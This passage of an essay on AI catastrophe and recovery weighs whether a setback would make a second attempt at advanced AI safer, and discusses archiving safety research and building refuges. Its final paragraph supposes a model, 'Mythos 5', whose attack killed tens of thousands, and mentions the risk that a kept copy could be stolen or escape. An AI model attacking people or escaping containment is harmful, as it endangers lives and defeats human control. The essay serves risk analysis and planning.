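The strongest argument that a setback could help is that if a disaster set industry back further than science and social progress, people might be wiser by the time they faced advanced AI again. Beckstead considered and rejected this argument in the post that GiveWell published. He thought it very hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance, because nobody knows what work it will require, and much of the preparation becomes easier as the technology approaches. But the character of the people and institutions in charge matters whatever the technology turns out to be, so he was more worried about it declining than hopeful about gains from delay.

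In the comments, Soeren Mindermann objected that extra time might also improve people and institutions, in the best case through several centuries of social progress like the last few. He also suggested that a disaster caused by a failure to coordinate might teach countries to coordinate better in general. Beckstead replied that many wars had resulted from such failures, and they didn't seem to have helped countries cooperate on climate change. He granted that institutions might improve with time, but saw no reason to expect a disaster to slow technology more than it slowed social progress. He also expected civilization on its current path to be reasonably well prepared, which left more room for a disaster to make things worse than better.

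This last step depends on how much danger people think they are already in. Beckstead wrote in 2015, when advanced AI seemed distant to most people. Someone who now puts the chance of a great future without a slowdown at 20%, as Plan A does, has less to lose from a change of course. Davidson makes a similar point about overhang. If the present path were 99% likely to end in extinction, a much faster intelligence explosion could hardly make things worse, but if the risk were 10%, it could.

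Beckstead's point about preparing in advance also applies less to a short halt. After the blackout, researchers would still have the models that caused the trouble and would be preparing for systems only a few years away. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the usefulness of a slowdown depends on how close researchers already are to the systems they are preparing for. Researchers who had slowed down to study safety before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have had to discard most of their results.

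A halt of a few years offers the best chance to use the time well, but it also brings the most pressure to end it early. After such a halt, the second attempt would probably be safer than the first if governments had agreed on how to restart, and more dangerous if they hadn't. For a collapse lasting centuries, there is little basis for estimating the risk, which might reasonably be the same as in the first attempt, with a wide margin on both sides.

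### Archives and refuges

To keep knowledge from being lost, MacAskill mainly proposes storing it on durable media. Acid-free paper and microfilm can survive for centuries in decent conditions. People can read these, and text etched into metal, with simple tools. He suggests storing the most important alignment findings in several places, together with general science. He also raises the possibility of preserving copies of aligned AI systems, but thinks this would be technically difficult.

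When a reader asked whether someone should print AI safety papers and store them somewhere safe, MacAskill replied that this could cost very little and have very high value per dollar. Another reader had already made a downloadable archive of AI safety material but hadn't updated it for a couple of years. Because such an archive goes out of date quickly, a third reader proposed an updated record of each year's most important papers.

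The reader who thought the key ideas would fit into a small book doubted that archives would make much difference, because civilization was unlikely to struggle without them. Archived research on AI safety could also teach its readers how to build AI. An archive could reduce this risk by leaving out training methods and focusing on failures, tests and the history of the disaster, which would also be least likely to go out of date.

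Even a small chance of success might justify the cost of an archive. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI disaster ends industry and people eventually recover. Suppose also that an archive has a one-in-ten chance of surviving, being read and lowering the existential risk from the second attempt by one percentage point. The archive would then reduce total existential risk by one in 100,000, twice the estimated benefit of the $500 billion coal purchase described earlier. Printing and storing a few thousand books in several countries might cost a few million dollars.

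Refuges are harder to justify. MacAskill suggests secure, well-stocked sites that could preserve advanced skills and equipment through a global catastrophe. Beckstead had studied shelters as a way to help humanity recover from catastrophes that would otherwise cause extinction, and concluded that additional shelters had relatively limited potential. Shulman noted that refuges already receive substantial funding for other reasons. A refuge meant to preserve knowledge would have different needs from one meant to keep people alive, particularly engineers willing to live there and train successors. If it succeeded, the world would recover sooner but also reach advanced AI sooner.

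After a less severe disaster, the urgent task would be to keep the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute was able to investigate Mythos 5's attack in detail because it could still run the model. But frightened officials might order companies to delete a model that had killed tens of thousands of people. Keeping one copy on a machine with no outside connection would carry some risk of theft or escape, but without that copy engineers might never find out why the disaster happened.
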